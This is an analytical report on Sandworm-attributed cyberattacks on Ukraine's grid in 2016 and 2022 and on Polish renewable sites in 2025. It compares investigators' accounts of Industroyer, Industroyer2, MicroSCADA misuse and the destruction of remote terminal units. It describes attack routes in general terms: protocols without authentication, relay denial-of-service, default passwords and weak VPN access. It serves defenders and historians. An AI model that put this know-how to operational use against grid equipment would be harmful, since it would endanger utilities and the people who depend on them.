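Pivnichna receives electricity at 330 kilovolts and lowers the voltage for Kyiv's distribution network. Its remote terminal units went offline at 11:53 p.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017), and the power was back by 1:05 a.m. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) quotes a Facebook post by Ukrenergo's acting head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, who said his staff promptly switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring the supply 30 minutes later, and finished within an hour and 15 minutes.

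Kovalchuk put the loss at 200 MW, about a fifth of what Kyiv consumes at night, in remarks to Reuters that appear in UNIAN's *Ukraine probes suspected cyberattack on Kyiv power grid*. That is more than the 130 MW or so that the three distributors lost in 2015, but it lasted only 72 minutes. The undelivered energy therefore came to at most

200 MW × 1.2 h = 240 MWh.

Tucker (2016), in *Ukrainian Power Company “99% Certain” Blackout Result of Cyber Attack*, puts the number of people affected at 100,000 to 200,000, which looks like a rough estimate. The 2015 attack reached more people, affecting 225,000 customers.

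Ukrenergo at first named both hacking and equipment failure as possible causes of the outage. Kovalchuk told Tucker that he was "99 percent" sure it was an attack. Sean McBride of the security company FireEye also suspected an attack, because three transmission lines were unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance, but he had low confidence in that judgment. UNIAN reports that Ukrenergo's specialists had also found data in its network traffic that did not belong to the standard protocols. The company put all its automated facilities under local control until the official investigation ended, according to UAWire's *Ukrainian power company claims that blackouts in Kyiv could have been caused*. In January 2017 Ukrenergo confirmed that the outage was caused by a cyberattack, according to *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017).

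Kovalchuk believed that the attackers chose Pivnichna because it was one of the company's most automated substations. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), written by the same three SANS specialists who analysed the 2015 attack, cites a series of YouTube videos about the upgrades there. The distributors attacked in 2015 had attracted intruders for a similar reason.

### How the intruders reached the control network

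How the attackers first entered Ukrenergo's office network is unknown. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, thinks they may have used phishing emails as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout, and that they were inside by October at the latest. Marina Krotofil of Honeywell, who assisted in the investigation, told Polityuk and colleagues that the intruders had probably been hiding there for about six months, or since about June. Researchers cited by E-ISAC date a new wave of phishing against Ukrainian organisations to July. The October date is the firmest because it rests on traces investigators recovered after the attack.

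The later steps are better documented. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, had logs and forensic data from the incident, whereas the analysts of June 2017 had worked mainly from samples of the software. The logs show that on 1 December the intruders were on a server that was connected to the office network and gave access to the control network. They created two accounts, gave them privileges and turned off the server's event log in about a minute, which led Slowik to conclude that they used a script.

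Little happened for the next eleven days. On 12 December the intruders moved to three database servers, which probably stored readings from the control system and so had connections to many other machines. From there, they tried a single administrator password on more than 100 computers, addressing each by name. Slowik takes this as a sign that they had already explored the control network thoroughly, although the logs that might have recorded that exploration are missing. They checked their access until about 15 December, and by 17 December they were copying Industroyer to the computers that communicated with grid equipment.

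Accounts differ on how the intruders put Industroyer in place. Cherepanov (2017), in the ESET white paper *Win32/Industroyer*, describes a purpose-built backdoor as the core component, through which the attackers controlled all the others. Slowik confirms that the backdoor was on the compromised machines but finds no sign that the intruders used it to do this. Stolen passwords, standard administration tools and some short scripts were enough. The intruders' password-stealing program was publicly available, and they had barely disguised it.

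Slowik acknowledges that the backdoor may have served a purpose not recorded in the surviving logs. His conclusion still matters to defenders, because the backdoor and the password-stealing program were the only parts of the attack that antivirus software would typically have caught. He writes that even a junior penetration tester, someone paid to attempt break-ins, would recognise the techniques. In this respect the break-in was much like that of 2015, and the specialised skill went into the software that the intruders brought with them.

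### What Industroyer does

Industroyer is a set of programs started by a launcher with a timer. The intruders installed the launcher as a background service on a computer that could reach the grid equipment. It waited until a date and time written into its code, then started the attack module they had chosen for that computer. One or two hours later, depending on the version, it started a wiper.

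Each attack module handles a particular way of communicating with grid equipment:

- IEC 101, an older protocol, reaches remote terminal units over serial lines.
- IEC 104 carries the same kinds of command over modern networks.
- IEC 61850 connects devices inside a substation. This module can search the local network for equipment that controls breakers.
- OPC DA lets control software from different manufacturers exchange data. This module acts on the infected computer itself and sends nothing onward to other devices.

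The modules for IEC 101 and IEC 104 can shut down the utility's own communication program and take its place. They then send commands to open or close breakers. The IEC 101 module, for example, switches its targets off, on and off again. The remote terminal units carry out these commands because neither protocol verifies the sender.

The IEC 104 module can also repeat a command endlessly. According to Dragos, if an operator tries to close a breaker from the control room, the software opens it again. The utility would then have to send a crew, who would probably cut the substation's communications and operate the equipment on site. Dragos expected such an outage to last a few hours. Ukrenergo's staff also switched to manual mode, but they restored power in a little over an hour.

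The wiper stops Windows from starting, overwrites files and crashes the computer. The files it targets include those that describe a substation's equipment and settings, particularly those of control products made by the Swiss-Swedish company ABB. A utility without copies elsewhere would have to rebuild its configuration before it could properly restore remote control.

The attackers had also planned another round. One launcher was set to start a package combining the IEC 61850 and OPC DA modules at 06:30 universal time on Tuesday, 20 December, which was 8:30 a.m. in Kyiv. Slowik found that the programmers had built this package before the first outage, so it was not an improvised response to Ukrenergo's quick recovery. He suggests that the combination may have been meant to get around a safety interlock, since some switches cannot open while the breaker beside them is closed. None of the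 investigators describes a second outage that day. Ukrenergo's move to local control may have helped prevent one, but this is a guess.

### Software compared with people at the controls

In 2015, the intruders had to operate the distributors' management systems by hand. Industroyer bypassed the operators' screens and sent commands in the equipment's own protocols, so no one had to be at the controls when the power was cut. Its timers also let the attackers coordinate action on many computers, which had taken a team the year before.

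The software made the 2016 attack less flexible than the 2015 one. When staff disabled an account in 2015, the intruders switched to another. Dragos notes that the IEC 104 module has no interactive capability, so the attackers had to put the right targets in its configuration file beforehand, and any mistake they made there would remain when the module ran.

The attackers also automated only the end of a long manual operation. Krotofil told Polityuk and colleagues that "quite a few people" took part, including an engineer who understood power systems. Dragos thinks two groups of programmers probably wrote the software, one building the framework and the other supplying the knowledge of grid protocols. Someone also had to find out which equipment each infected computer could reach before choosing a module for it.

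E-ISAC points out that intruders with a secure position in the control network could probably have caused the same outage at a single substation without Industroyer, by using the company's own tools or a simple script. That was one reason Dragos thought the developers intended Industroyer for more than one site.

The software did less lasting harm than the manual attack of 2015. Dragos writes that some of the distributors hit that year went without automated control for "upwards of a year", though other accounts support only about two months. The published accounts describe no comparable loss at Ukrenergo.

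### Whether the timer fits the outage

One of the launcher's two dates was 17 December, the date of the outage. Cherepanov relies on this match in calling it "very probable" that Industroyer caused the outage, and so does WeLiveSecurity's *Industroyer* (2017), a post on ESET's news site. The hour fits less well, because Slowik gives the trigger as 22:27 universal time (12:27 a.m. on 18 December in Kyiv), 34 minutes after the substation went offline.

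| Event | Counted from the reported outage | Counted from the timer |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers open | 11:53 p.m. | 12:27 a.m. |
| Staff begin restoring power | about 12:23 a.m. | about 12:57 a.m. |
| Wiper starts, one-hour version | 12:53 a.m. | 1:27 a.m. |
| Power fully restored | about 1:08 a.m. | about 1:42 a.m. |
| Wiper starts, two-hour version | 1:53 a.m. | 2:27 a.m. |

(The restoration times apply Kovalchuk's 30 and 75 minutes to each starting point.)

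Reports of the outage fit the earlier start time well. UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack* also reports that the power failed just before midnight and returned shortly after 1:00 a.m. If the breakers had opened at 12:27, the outage would have lasted only 38 minutes, based on the end time C4ISRNET gives. These reports may all rely on Ukrenergo, so they may not be independent, but it seems unlikely that both the start and end times are wrong by half an hour. A time zone mistake would not explain the gap either, because the zones around Ukraine differ by whole hours.

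The clock on the infected computer may have been half an hour fast, or another launcher may have had an earlier time, since Slowik lists his two only as examples. Or the intruders may have opened the breakers some other way, and the timer may have gone off after the outage had begun. Slowik does not address the discrepancy. E-ISAC judged that Ukrenergo's timeline matched the software's. It compared only the dates for the launcher, but it also thought that timestamps from two modules, shortly after 2:30 a.m. on 18 December, fitted the restoration of power and the approximate start of the wiper.

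Dragos reads those timestamps as the times, in an unknown time zone, when programmers compiled the IEC 104 module and the wiper, turning source code into working programs. If the timestamps are in Kyiv time, this happened after the power came back. The programmers could have compiled the files before the outage only if their clock was at least three hours ahead of Kyiv. The developers had blanked the usual timestamps in both files, so the remaining ones may also be unreliable.

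Industroyer remains a plausible cause. In August 2017 E-ISAC rated its involvement at 3 out of 5, "possibly true", chiefly because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding it. (Robert M. Lee, one of the three authors, took no part in the scoring because he ran Dragos.) Slowik's logs have since provided much of the missing confirmation. They show the intruders copying the modules to computers in the victim's control network on the day of the attack. Industroyer was almost certainly in place that night, but it is still unclear whether the timer that investigators recovered is the one that opened the breakers.

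### How widely the software could be used

ESET and Dragos published on the same day and disagreed about how far the danger extended. In his white paper, Cherepanov warns that the attackers could adapt the software to "any comparable environment". ESET's shorter article, quoted in Texas Electric News' *ESET Publishes Technical Details on the Newly Identified Virus*, calls it "universal", meaning that it could attack any industrial control system that used some of the same protocols. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness* repeated the warning and gave traffic control and waterworks as examples.

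Dragos agreed that the software could be used against other power grids. It considered the software ready for reuse in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia, where utilities use the same protocols, and thought a small addition, such as a module for the DNP3 protocol, would make it effective in North America. It called the threat to other industries hypothetical. Dragos thought new protocol modules alone would not be enough there, because the attackers had shown no knowledge of physical processes other than electricity supply.

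The two companies were partly talking about different things. ESET was right in the sense that a command in a shared protocol can reach a pump as well as a breaker. But Dragos's argument is stronger for anything beyond electricity, because opening a breaker has much the same effect in any grid, whereas an attacker at a waterworks would have to know what each valve does and what happens when it closes.

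Even within the electricity sector, reusing the malware would have taken work. Dragos observes, in discussing earlier malware, that two substations owned by the same company can be almost entirely different. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested Industroyer without access to the specialised equipment used at the target, and WeLiveSecurity notes that some components were designed to target particular ABB and Siemens products. The known successor, Industroyer2, appeared in 2022, again in Ukraine's power grid.

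Dragos also estimated that an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks, assuming the equipment survived.

### The first reading: a limited outage, perhaps a trial

An hour's blackout seemed a small result for so much preparation, and early commentators tried to explain it. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure suggested to Reuters, in remarks that UNIAN carried, that the attackers wanted either to show Ukrainians that their government could not protect them or to provide cover for another operation. In Archer News' *Hackers struck Ukraine, researchers say*, Krotofil said that the attackers could have done more damage but that this seemingly "wasn't intended".

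Dragos wrote in June 2017 that many elements of the attack looked like a "proof of concept", because the software could do more than the attackers had made it do. E-ISAC also thought the attackers might have been testing their software or demonstrating what it could do. Lee was behind both documents, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

The small outage is weak evidence for the trial theory, because an ambitious attack that mostly failed would also have produced one. Krotofil had already hinted at this in January 2017, when she told Polityuk and colleagues that the attack was "not meant to be on a large scale", but also that the intruders had attacked more than they managed to disrupt and "couldn't achieve all their goals".

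Alongside the breaker modules, ESET had found a tool that fitted neither a demonstration nor a short blackout. It targeted Siemens SIPROTEC protective relays, using a known flaw to make a relay stop responding until someone restarted it by hand. Siemens had released a fix in July 2015, but many utilities had not installed it. Dragos, which had not yet obtained the tool, considered it in 2017 a possible way to make an outage spread. With relays disabled, a disturbance at one substation could cut off others.

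### The 2019 reassessment: an outage as preparation for damage

In 2019 Slowik proposed a different purpose in a paper for Dragos, *Reassessing the 2016 Ukraine Electric Power Event as a Protection-Focused Attack*. In its summary, Dragos describes the power cut as only an initial step in an attack whose last phase was to disable protective equipment, which could have led to physical destruction, but concedes that the attack failed as carried out.

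*New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) sets out the order of events on which the argument depends. Dragos had obtained Ukrenergo's network logs from a government body that it would not name. According to its reconstruction, the attackers first opened every breaker in the substation. About an hour later, they wiped the computers staff used to monitor it. They directed the relay tool at four protective relays only after that.

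Slowik thinks the attackers were counting on engineers to hurry to reconnect the equipment by hand after a blackout in the capital. With their screens gone, the engineers would probably not notice that the relays had stopped working. If too much current then flowed through a line or transformer, nothing would disconnect it in time. Sergio Caltagirone, who directed threat intelligence at Dragos, told Greenberg that the victim's response is what ultimately causes the harm.

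The scale of the operation is further evidence. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports Slowik's finding that the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended. Dragos believed that if everything had worked, the outage would have been wider than the one in 2015 and could have lasted "months or longer". Two years earlier, the company had ruled out an outage lasting weeks. The difference between the two estimates depends almost entirely on whether transformers and other heavy equipment would have survived.

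Slowik's 2018 paper had given a less alarming explanation for the relay tool. It listed the tool among the means of impeding recovery, because relays of this type also help carry commands and readings between the substation and its operators. On that view, disabling the relays was another way to keep staff from regaining control.

The order of events is some evidence against this. By the time the four relays were disabled, the wiper had already taken out the station's computers and, with them, most of the staff's remote control. Disabling the relays would have removed little more of that control, but it would have removed the protection they still provided. It is therefore reasonable to prefer the theory that the attackers wanted to remove protection, though the logs record only what they did, not why.

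The timing doesn't fit either explanation well. By Kovalchuk's account, staff began restoring power at about 12:23 a.m. and finished soon after 1:00. The relay step therefore came at the very end of the recovery with the one-hour version of the wiper, and after all the power was back with the two-hour version. Greenberg mentions that Ukrenergo's operators may simply have been too quick for the attackers. The distributors had needed three to six hours in 2015, and attackers who planned around that would have expected the substation to still be without power when the relays failed. This would explain the long delays, but nobody has evidence that the attackers reasoned this way.

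### Why the relay step failed, and whether it could have worked

The relay tool never reached its four target relays, which kept working. Slowik reported in 2018 that its developers got the attack message right but made an elementary programming error in handling network addresses, so the messages went to the wrong places. The target list was built into the tool, so the attackers could not have corrected it on the spot by supplying another list. Greenberg later wrote, more tentatively, that Dragos suspected a configuration mistake.

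Even without the error, the tool might not have damaged anything. Dragos assumed that the attackers chose this Siemens model because Pivnichna had it, but E-ISAC noted that the 2017 analyses did not establish whether the targeted relays were installed or reachable. Ukrenergo may also have applied the fix from Siemens. Substations commonly have backup relays, which Greenberg says could have prevented a disaster. Dragos acknowledged that it did not know enough about Ukrenergo's safety systems to work out the consequences.

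Even with every relay disabled, reconnecting healthy lines and transformers would not normally destroy them. That would also take an overload or short circuit at that time, serious enough that only a relay could have saved the equipment. The attackers could make such an accident more likely by rushing the staff and preventing them from seeing the state of the grid, but they could not count on it.

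By December 2016, the idea of destroying grid equipment through its protection system was almost ten years old. In 2007, in what became known as the Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending digital commands to its protective relay. The commands made the relay disconnect the generator and reconnect it out of step with the grid, which strained the machine until it failed. The program was 30 lines long, according to Wired's *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* (2020).

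Michael Assante, who led the test and later co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analyses, saw the connection as soon as ESET published its findings. He told Wired in 2017 that the relay tool was "definitely a big deal" and described how violently a transformer can burn. By October 2020, when the United States charged six alleged members of Sandworm, Wired was describing the 2016 attack as apparently designed to damage equipment, a theory that had been new a year earlier.

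The Aurora test proved that commands to a relay can destroy a large machine, but it supports Slowik's theory less than the comparison suggests. In Idaho, the relay caused the damage directly by switching at the wrong moments, and the engineers controlled both the relay and the generator. At Pivnichna, the tool would only have disabled the relays, and any damage would have depended on a fault that the attackers had no evident means of causing.

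## 2022: two further attempts on Ukraine's grid

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, intruders were already inside the network of a regional Ukrainian electricity company. On 8 April they tried to cut power there with a rewritten version of Industroyer, the software that had switched off a Kyiv substation in 2016, but defenders stopped them. On 10 October intruders probably opened breakers at a Ukrainian utility by sending commands through the utility's own control software. Investigators attribute both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group that the United States identifies as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

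### What Industroyer2 was set to do

ESET investigated the April attack with CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, and both published findings on 12 April. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) describes a smaller tool than the 2016 original, using only one of its four protocols, IEC 104. ESET has high confidence that the programmers built it from the same source code. The programmers wrote the list of targets into the program, so they would have had to rebuild it for each new victim.

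Industroyer2 first shuts down the utility's communication program and renames it so that it cannot restart. It then connects to the devices on its list and sends them commands. For *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, Salazar, Castro and colleagues ran a copy against simulated substations and found that it follows the protocol's rules much more closely than the 2016 module, which ignored replies and sent two messages a second for as long as it ran. Industroyer2 sends one message every five seconds and disconnects when it has gone through its list. The paper suggests the attackers may have slowed it down to avoid setting off alarms.

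Because Industroyer2 does not keep repeating its commands, operators with working screens could have closed the breakers again. That probably made the wipers more important. The attackers brought wipers for Windows, Linux and Solaris computers, and ESET believes they wanted to slow the recovery and keep operators from regaining control.

How many substations they aimed at is uncertain. ESET's copy lists eight devices, and Idaho National Laboratory writes of eight substations, apparently counting one for each device. Salazar and colleagues had a different copy, which lists three devices with 68 switching points, 44 of them on a single device. They take all 68 to be breakers, some of which the program would also have closed (the paper gives both 16 and 28). At one message every five seconds, a single command to each of the 44 would take

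44 × 5 s = 220 s,

or a little under four minutes.

According to TechTarget's *Industroyer2*, Anton Cherepanov of ESET said at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022 that the attackers had instead designed the program to disable breaker-failure protection, a backup that opens neighbouring breakers when one fails to open. If some of the 68 points belonged to that protection, the program would have opened fewer breakers than Salazar and colleagues count, but a fault during the attack would have been more dangerous.

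In AP's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted*, deputy energy minister Farid Safarov says that 2 million people would have lost electricity if the attack had succeeded. But The Digital Insider's *Russia's Sandworm hackers attempted a third blackout in Ukraine* attributes the figure to Safarov as the number of people living in the company's area. The figure is therefore probably the population of the whole area, and an attack on some of its substations might have affected only some of those people.

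A wider collapse was less likely. Salazar and colleagues simulated attacks on a large North American grid, which usually survived when the attacker tripped about 100 devices or fewer. A grid at war may have less margin than the one they modeled.

### How the defenders stopped it

The intruders had been in the company's network since at least 17 February, seven weeks before the attack. ESET could not establish how they got in or how they crossed from the office to the control network. The program itself dates from 23 March. ESET's timeline for Friday 8 April, converted to Kyiv time, is:

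- 5:58 p.m.: the wipers are due to start on some Windows, Linux and Solaris machines.
- 6:02 p.m.: an intruder schedules Industroyer2.
- 7:10 p.m.: Industroyer2 is due to run.
- 7:20 p.m.: a wiper is due to erase it from the same computer.

Idaho National Laboratory gives local times two hours earlier, but the Linux wiper was set to run at 5:58 p.m. local time, which supports this conversion. Victor Zhora, deputy head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the attackers had chosen an hour when people were home from work and turning on the news.

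CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* reports that Ukrainian authorities heard of a possible compromise from unnamed "partners" the day before. Zhora later credited data from ESET and Microsoft, which both have a large presence on Ukrainian networks. CERT-UA then contacted the company and found the malware. TechTarget quotes ESET's Robert Lipovsky as saying that the malware's developers made mistakes that helped the defenders, but gives no details. In April, Zhora declined to explain how the defenders had succeeded and said, "It looks that we were very lucky."

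Accounts differ on how far the attack got. MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023), an entry in a widely used American catalogue of attack methods, states that defenders discovered the program before its deployment and that it had no impact. The first claim is hard to reconcile with ESET's finding that an intruder had already scheduled the program to run on a company computer. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the company probably realised what was happening just before the commands went out. AP reports that the attackers disrupted one component of a station's control system.

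CERT-UA first said it had caught the wipers before the attackers could use them. In August, however, speakers at Black Hat said the Windows wiper had caused more disruption than Industroyer2. The August account is probably more accurate, since investigators had had four months to examine the computers.

### Nine substations or one line

On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review reported that CERT-UA had said in an earlier, private advisory that the attackers had temporarily switched off nine substations. Zhora called the advisory preliminary and maintained that the attack had not affected the electricity supply. Later that day, his agency said in another statement, quoted by CyberScoop, that it now knew of only one substation, "with up to nine outgoing transmission lines", and that one of those lines may have been briefly idle, possibly because of a fault-tolerance mechanism.

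The number nine appears in both versions, so whoever drafted the advisory may have confused lines with substations. That would make the last statement the most accurate. But the same government issued all these versions and had good reason in wartime not to confirm a Russian success, and nobody has published the company's switching records. Officials have publicly stood by, at most, a short interruption on one line. The larger claim is doubtful, but the public evidence cannot rule it out.

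### October: commands from the utility's own software

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, made the October 2022 attack public on 9 November 2023 in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). The report's earliest evidence of the intruders is from June 2022, on a server that faced the internet. From there they reached a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. One of the virtual computers held MicroSCADA, the software that controlled the utility's substations. The intruders may have had access to it for up to three months.

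MicroSCADA has a programming language that engineers can use to automate switching. On 10 October the intruders ran a short script that started one of MicroSCADA's own tools and gave it a prepared file, which probably contained commands to open breakers. The control server would have passed these on to the substations as if an operator had issued them. The utility was running an obsolete version that left this command function enabled by default, although the manufacturer had disabled it by default in a 2014 release.

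Two days later the intruders released a wiper in the office network. It did not reach the control server, although they had deleted some of their traces there and a wiper would have removed more. Proska and colleagues think separate people or teams may have failed to coordinate.

Mandiant estimates that the intruders may have prepared the part of the attack aimed at the control system "in as little as two months". That is the time between their first likely access to MicroSCADA, in about July, and 23 September, the date on the script that started the process. They may have worked for only part of that time. Mandiant never recovered the command file, so the intruders could also have finished it after that date.

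### The missiles of 10 October

The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the utility's city. Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* reports 84 cruise missiles and 24 drone attacks across 20 cities. The script was ready 17 days before the outage, so the intruders may have been waiting for a particular moment, but Mandiant says it has too little evidence to link the hacking to the strikes.

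Mandiant has not disclosed the place, the length of the outage or the number of people affected, partly for secrecy and partly because it could not isolate the effects of the hacking. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant said in The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* that the strikes also led to deliberate emergency shutdowns lasting several hours, and that the company could not separate their effects from those of the attack. Any customer count to compare with the 225,000 of 2015 would therefore be a guess.

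The missing command file also leaves a gap in the public evidence that the attack caused the outage. Proska and colleagues write that the attack "resulted in an unscheduled power outage", but only that it "likely" tripped the breakers. They do not publish evidence connecting the attack to the outage, such as a log of breaker positions. The investigators worked with the utility and Ukraine's security service and presumably saw more than they published, so it is reasonable to accept their conclusion. There is still less public evidence for it than for the cause of the 2015 outage, which operators watched happen on their own screens.

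### Did the choice of method decide the outcome?

The two cases suggest that defenders can catch purpose-built attack software but will miss commands that come from the owner's control system. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, told Dark Reading that Sandworm's attempts with tools like Industroyer had ended up "failing because they were discovered". He said defenders could not simply search for the October method with signatures, the known patterns antivirus software uses to recognise malicious files.

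Good technical evidence supports this. By 2022 researchers had been studying Industroyer for five years, and Industroyer2 shares much of its code. In October, a legitimate MicroSCADA program sent the commands. Mandiant used antivirus logs from the control computer to work out when the intruders' scripts had run, so antivirus software was evidently present and did not prevent the attack.

The record of outcomes is much weaker evidence. In the four attacks on Ukraine's grid from 2015 to 2022, intruders used the utilities' own controls twice, in December 2015 and October 2022, and cut power both times. They used purpose-built software twice and probably succeeded once, in 2016. Even if the method made no difference, a single failure among the four attacks would have had an even chance of being one that used purpose-built software.

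The April attack may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with Industroyer2. Nobody has said what the partners noticed the day before. It could have been the program, the intruders' movements or one of the wipers, a version of which ESET had found at a Ukrainian bank on 14 March. The attackers also set the first wipers to start 72 minutes before the breakers were due to open, which could have alerted the staff in time to act. In October they waited until two days after the outage to run the wiper, and an attacker with purpose-built software could do the same.

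The two companies may also have had different defences. The October victim ran obsolete control software, and The Record cites a report in which Ukraine's cybersecurity agency blames poor separation between the office and control networks. A utility with a current version of MicroSCADA would have been harder to attack in this way, although Mandiant expects Sandworm could develop similar methods for other manufacturers' systems.

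Uneven publicity may also distort the comparison. A failed attack that leaves new malware behind gives security companies something to analyse and name. If an intruder tried and failed to misuse a utility's own software, the utility might never recognise the attempt, or might choose not to disclose it during a war. There could be several such failures for every publicly known success.

Mandiant also argues that using the owner's tools probably saved the attackers time and resources. The dates alone do not show this. In April the known intrusion lasted seven weeks, and the program was 16 days old on the day of the attack. In October the intruders had been inside for at least three months, and their script was 17 days old. Mandiant may well be right about the total effort, because the April team started with existing source code that must have taken far longer to write than a short script.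 But a group that already has such code can evidently adapt it quickly.

Malicious commands can be detected even when they come from trusted software. For Industroyer2, Salazar and colleagues propose checking whether it makes sense for so many breakers to operate at once in three substations. The same check would work for commands sent through MicroSCADA, because it depends on what the commands do, not which program sent them. But it would also raise false alarms whenever operators had to disconnect large areas for legitimate reasons, as they did in Ukraine on 10 October.

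## Poland, December 2025: remote control lost at some thirty wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, attackers destroyed remote-control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which heat nearby buildings, that day. CERT Polska, which led the investigation, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. In Ukraine, attackers had either used control rooms that commanded many substations or targeted one large substation. The Polish farms were small sites with separate connections to the grid, and the attackers had to break into each one.

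### The substation between the farm and the grid

A wind or solar farm feeds its electricity into a substation called the grid connection point, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the distribution network. The regional distribution operator monitors and controls the connection through a remote terminal unit in the substation. The substation also has protective relays, a local operator screen and serial converters like those in the Ukrainian substations. A mobile-network router often provides the backup link to the distribution operator, and sometimes the main one.

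Every affected farm used a FortiGate, a combined firewall and VPN device, for remote servicing. CERT Polska found that all of these devices accepted VPN logins from the internet without a second login factor. The Ukrainian distributors had not required a second factor for VPN logins ten years earlier either.

It is uncertain how the attackers got past the FortiGates, because they reset the devices to factory settings that day and erased much of the evidence. They may have exploited known security flaws, which some of the devices had had for long periods, or used a stolen password. CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given them access to many farms. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but this gave little protection because the attackers had administrator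 rights on the device that controlled traffic between the segments.

### Destroying the controllers

Inside the substations, the attackers logged in with default passwords that manufacturers or installers had set and nobody had changed. They treated each kind of equipment differently:

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units, at most farms | Installed corrupt firmware | The units restarted endlessly |
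| Mikronika remote terminal units | Deleted all files | The units failed |
| Hitachi protective relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files | The relays shut down and could not restart |
| Computers running the local operator screen, in some cases | Ran a wiper called DynoWiper | The computers lost data |
| Serial converters, at every farm | Reset them, changed the password and set an unreachable address | Staff could no longer connect to them |

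Corrupt firmware had also ruined converters in the 2015 attack. The firmware used in Poland carried a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and corrupted it in advance. Some of the Hitachi units could have checked the firmware's digital signature, but no owner had switched the check on. The check might not have helped, because the software had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it.

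CERT Polska thinks the destruction was at least partly automated. The attackers worked through the devices in order of network address, and when an attack on one device failed, they did not go on to the next ones in that part of the network. A person would probably have skipped that device. The preparation took longer than the destruction. The attackers changed settings on an operator-screen computer on 8 December, and on Christmas Day they scanned the networks of all the farms that had Mikronika units.

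In 2016 the attackers' relay tool never reached its targets near Kyiv, but in Poland the relays stopped working. A fault while they were down could have damaged equipment, though CERT Polska reports no such damage.

### Why the power stayed on

Once the remote terminal units stopped working, the distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms. The farms kept generating power because they do not need the operators' commands to run.

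CERT Polska believes the attackers' access put generation at risk. Opening the breakers at a farm's connection point would have removed a source of electricity, which other power plants can usually replace, whereas the attacks in Ukraine cut off customers. CERT Polska says analyses indicate that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, but it does not give the farms' capacity. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* repeats an estimate of 1.2 gigawatts, about 5% of the country's output. If that covers only the farms, they average about 40 megawatts each.

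It is unclear why the attackers did not try to stop generation. They may not have known the sites well enough. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* says that such access could lead to operational effects if attackers learned more about how particular sites were configured. They may also have cared more about breaking equipment quickly. By destroying the remote terminal units, they gave up a way to send commands, whereas the 2015 intruders had opened the breakers first.

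Politicians gave conflicting accounts of the danger. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos, but The Record quotes his digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, as saying the incident came "very close to a blackout". In July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* stated that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two plants, so heat may have been mistaken for electricity.

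CERT Polska's reassurance about grid stability covers only the farms, not the heat and power plants, and only the conditions of those days. A national grid can also remain stable while a town loses power, as happened in Ukraine in 2015. Still, CERT Polska based its judgement on analysis of the grid, while neither Gawkowski's remark nor the British statement comes with a published explanation of how a blackout would have happened.

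### A rule that protected the distribution operators

Polish distribution operators typically require their control centres to communicate with a farm's substation over a serial link, using one of two grid protocols. The link carries readings and switching commands, but not the ordinary network traffic an intruder needs to log in to other computers. CERT Polska says this makes it less likely that someone who has taken over a farm can then attack the operator's network. Neither of its two reports on the attacks describes an intrusion into an operator's control system.

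The rule did not cover every connection, however, and the attackers used one of the others to reach a heat and power plant.

### The two heat and power plants

The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network as early as March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the intruders there late in the year were the same people. On 29 December the attackers used the plant's directory server to spread DynoWiper. Antivirus software did not recognise the file, but another security program, made by ESET, detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper on more than 100 computers. ESET found that the attackers tried three versions of the wiper that day.

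At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine. The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) had mentioned two plants in January, but the public learned how the attackers had reached the second one only in August, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The route ran through a wind farm:

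1. The attackers took over the farm's FortiGate.
2. From there they logged in to the substation's mobile router. Its link to the remote terminal unit was serial, as the distribution operator required, but the router had a second port, for administration, on the network behind the FortiGate. The operator had no rule about that port.
3. The router's SIM card gave access to a private mobile network that the distribution operator managed, separate from the public internet. Because of a configuration error, any device on this network could contact any other.
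4. On it the attackers found an industrial controller at the heat and power plant, still with its default password.
5. The controller was also connected to the plant's control network, so they could pass through it to the machinery.

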